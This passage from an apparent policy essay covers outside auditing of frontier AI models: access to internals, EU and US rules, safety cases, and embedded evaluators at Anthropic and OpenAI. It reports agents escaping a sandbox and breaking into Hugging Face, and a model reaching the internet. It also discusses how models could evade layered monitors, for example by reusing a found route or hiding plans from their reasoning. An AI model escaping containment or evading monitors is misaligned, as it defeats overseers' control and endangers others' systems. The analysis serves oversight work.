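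Access to internals might even help show that a model lacks a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that flatters users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect conversations in which it didn't flatter users this way. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. But a capable model probably does represent what a user has just said about politics, since it needs this to hold a sensible conversation. And if a classifier fails to find the information, it may still be there in a form the classifier can't detect.

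### Access without handing over the model

Most interpretability methods require a model's weights and activations, so researchers mainly apply them to models whose developers have published the weights. Orgad and colleagues point out that this is a problem because safety worries centre on the most powerful models, which are often closed to this kind of study.

Developers have reasons for keeping them closed. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and activations can give away more than one might expect. Suppose part of a layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce y = Wx. An auditor who sees both x and y for enough different inputs can write them as the columns of two tables, X and Y, and calculate

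W = YX⁻¹

If x has 5,000 entries, someone with 5,000 independent examples can recover that table of weights exactly, apart from rounding. A ban on sharing weights would therefore not protect them by itself, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

An auditor doesn't need her own copy of a model to run white-box tests. The developer can let her run code on the model through an interface that blocks downloading the weights, or give her a desk in a secure room. She could first develop the tests on a mock model that she can examine freely. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely handle secrets under contract. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. Some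 of these researchers worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from better access, but their argument about what each technique requires doesn't depend on that.

Short deadlines also limit what auditors can check. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Even with full access, an auditor who has five days may have to choose between tracing one suspicious behaviour and surveying many.

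### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose model to document how they trained and tested it, and to publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer could meet all these duties without examining a model's internal activations.

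Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but it doesn't define these in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose that best practice means evaluators can query the model and get minimal information about it, the state of the art means they can also access some of its internals and get substantial information, and more innovative processes mean they get full access and comprehensive information. Under this unofficial reading, a developer could offer evaluators little more than queries and still claim best practice. Charnock and colleagues would accept that for a minor update, but recommend full access when a model is far more capable than earlier ones or when the decision to release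 it depends on the results.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission could try to use these powers to have experts run probes on a closed model, but it can't demand interpretability results that the developer never produced.

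*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that American developers faced "no required oversight" from any federal agency as of early September 2026. State laws mostly require disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but not to provide evidence from inside a model.

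Two California bills dealt mainly with who could audit or certify AI models, which leaves open whether an auditor would have to look inside a model. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models and given developers of certified models some protection in court. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

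President Trump used the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to encourage companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord left open who would pay and what the auditors would see. US research policy addresses interpretability more directly. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan called for an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the defence research agency, but placed no duty on developers.

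### One claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can look for the weakest claim. Some claims, such as that an assistant cannot transfer more than £500, can be supported without examining the model's inner workings.

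A claim about what a model is trying to do is harder to support. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). OpenAI said that the assessments it arranged in November would complement its own safety cases. The part it gave to Apollo already resembles one. The overall question is whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess:

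1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If monitors catch a share d of attempts, and their misses are independent, the chance that they miss all of N attempts is

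(1 − d)ᴺ

If monitors have a 90% chance of catching each attempt to avoid them, three attempts would all go unnoticed one time in a thousand. If the chance is 30%, all three would go unnoticed about a third of the time, so a clean record would be weak evidence that there were no attempts. These figures assume that misses are independent, which may not be true, because a model that has found one way to avoid the monitors can use it again.

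White-box evidence could help establish d. OpenAI monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs in layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes first check the activations for suspicious patterns. Other models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should step in. Probes matter most when a model writes nothing suspicious, because the later layers examine only text and actions.

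OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, a model reached the internet and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

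This is good evidence that the system catches agents that act like those in July. But OpenAI already knew about that attack when it expanded the system, and the agents had written openly about what they were doing. The replay tested all the layers together, so it can't show how much the probes contributed or whether they would catch a model that kept its plans out of its reasoning. A blind test on models trained to subvert their tasks without writing about it would give an estimate, but subversion that is trained into a model may differ from subversion that arises naturally.

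A safety case also goes out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the claim about detection, one such condition would be that the developer has not retrained the model since testing the probes.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

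Outside reviewers have often worked from documents and conversations. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received internal materials and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. But a reviewer who reads what a company wrote can mainly check its reasoning, and can't discover what the company failed to look for.

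In September 2026, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. By mid-November both companies had made their first arrangements.

| Evaluator | Host | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
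| Apollo | OpenAI | Covert subversion and its detection | Selected models, training data and approved staff, for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, for six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Internal signals from training |

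Anthropic's arrangement is the broader one. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. METR would find it hard to check interpretability results such as a traced circuit without knowing how the model's parts fit together. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

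Other evaluators at Anthropic work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

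OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and can speak freely only to approved staff (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, notes that OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)).

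The rules on publication also limit what the public will learn. Apollo can't report what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The week before its October statement on these contracts, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about speaking to assessors.

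Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors whose main task is to study internals, and its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell their technology to several developers. One of them, Anthropic, had already invested $1 million in the company. Goodfire may well help OpenAI find problems that OpenAI's monitors miss, but a regulator should treat Goodfire's work as technical help from a supplier rather than an independent audit.

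### Should the law require a look inside?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei opposed legally requiring companies to use interpretability methods. He argued that the methods were so immature that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He instead wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He argued that this would let companies learn from one another and let the public see which behaved more responsibly.

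Disclosure is enough only if companies report their failures as well as their successes, someone can judge the reports, and customers or investors penalise companies that do badly. METR's criticism of the February report is some evidence that experts can judge what a company discloses. There is less evidence of penalties, since banks often rely on outside models they understand poorly, even for important work. Amodei himself has gone beyond disclosure by letting evaluators into Anthropic, though he did so voluntarily.

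Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want interpretability to become part of audits, certification, insurance and purchasing. Developers would design models in separable parts and keep permanent logs that link decisions to circuits. A certifier could repeat standard interventions on each new version to see whether a circuit worked as before, and an insurer could examine the circuits that matter for safety before setting a price.

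This proposal requires much more scientific progress. Developers would have to build readable models without losing too much performance, and two competent auditors would have to reach the same explanation of the same model. Sengupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that several different explanations can fit one behaviour, and warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny. Insurers would also need to know how often a model will cause a loss, which a circuit diagram doesn't show. The evidence from planted motives suggests that certification based on today's tools would often miss a hidden aim.

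A law requiring companies to pass a particular scan could also make the scan less informative, because they would have a reason to adjust training until the result is clean. That would defeat Amodei's aim of using the scan as a test that models are not trained to pass.

Lawmakers could instead require access and let auditors choose their methods, which is roughly the approach Brundage and colleagues take. They describe four levels of assurance. At each higher level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. To encourage adoption, they propose audit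 requirements in public purchasing, clearer insurance cover for AI risks, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

This largely answers Amodei's objection, because a law can specify what an auditor may examine without specifying a scan. Such a law would work only if there were enough skilled auditors, and if the companies they audit could not choose or pay them in ways that compromised their judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI, and who would therefore gain from the demand it would create. Even so, auditors may soon need access to internals. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing its alignment methods, wrote in September 2026 that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. If he is right, auditors will need access to weights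 and training records before anyone can settle which tools they should use.
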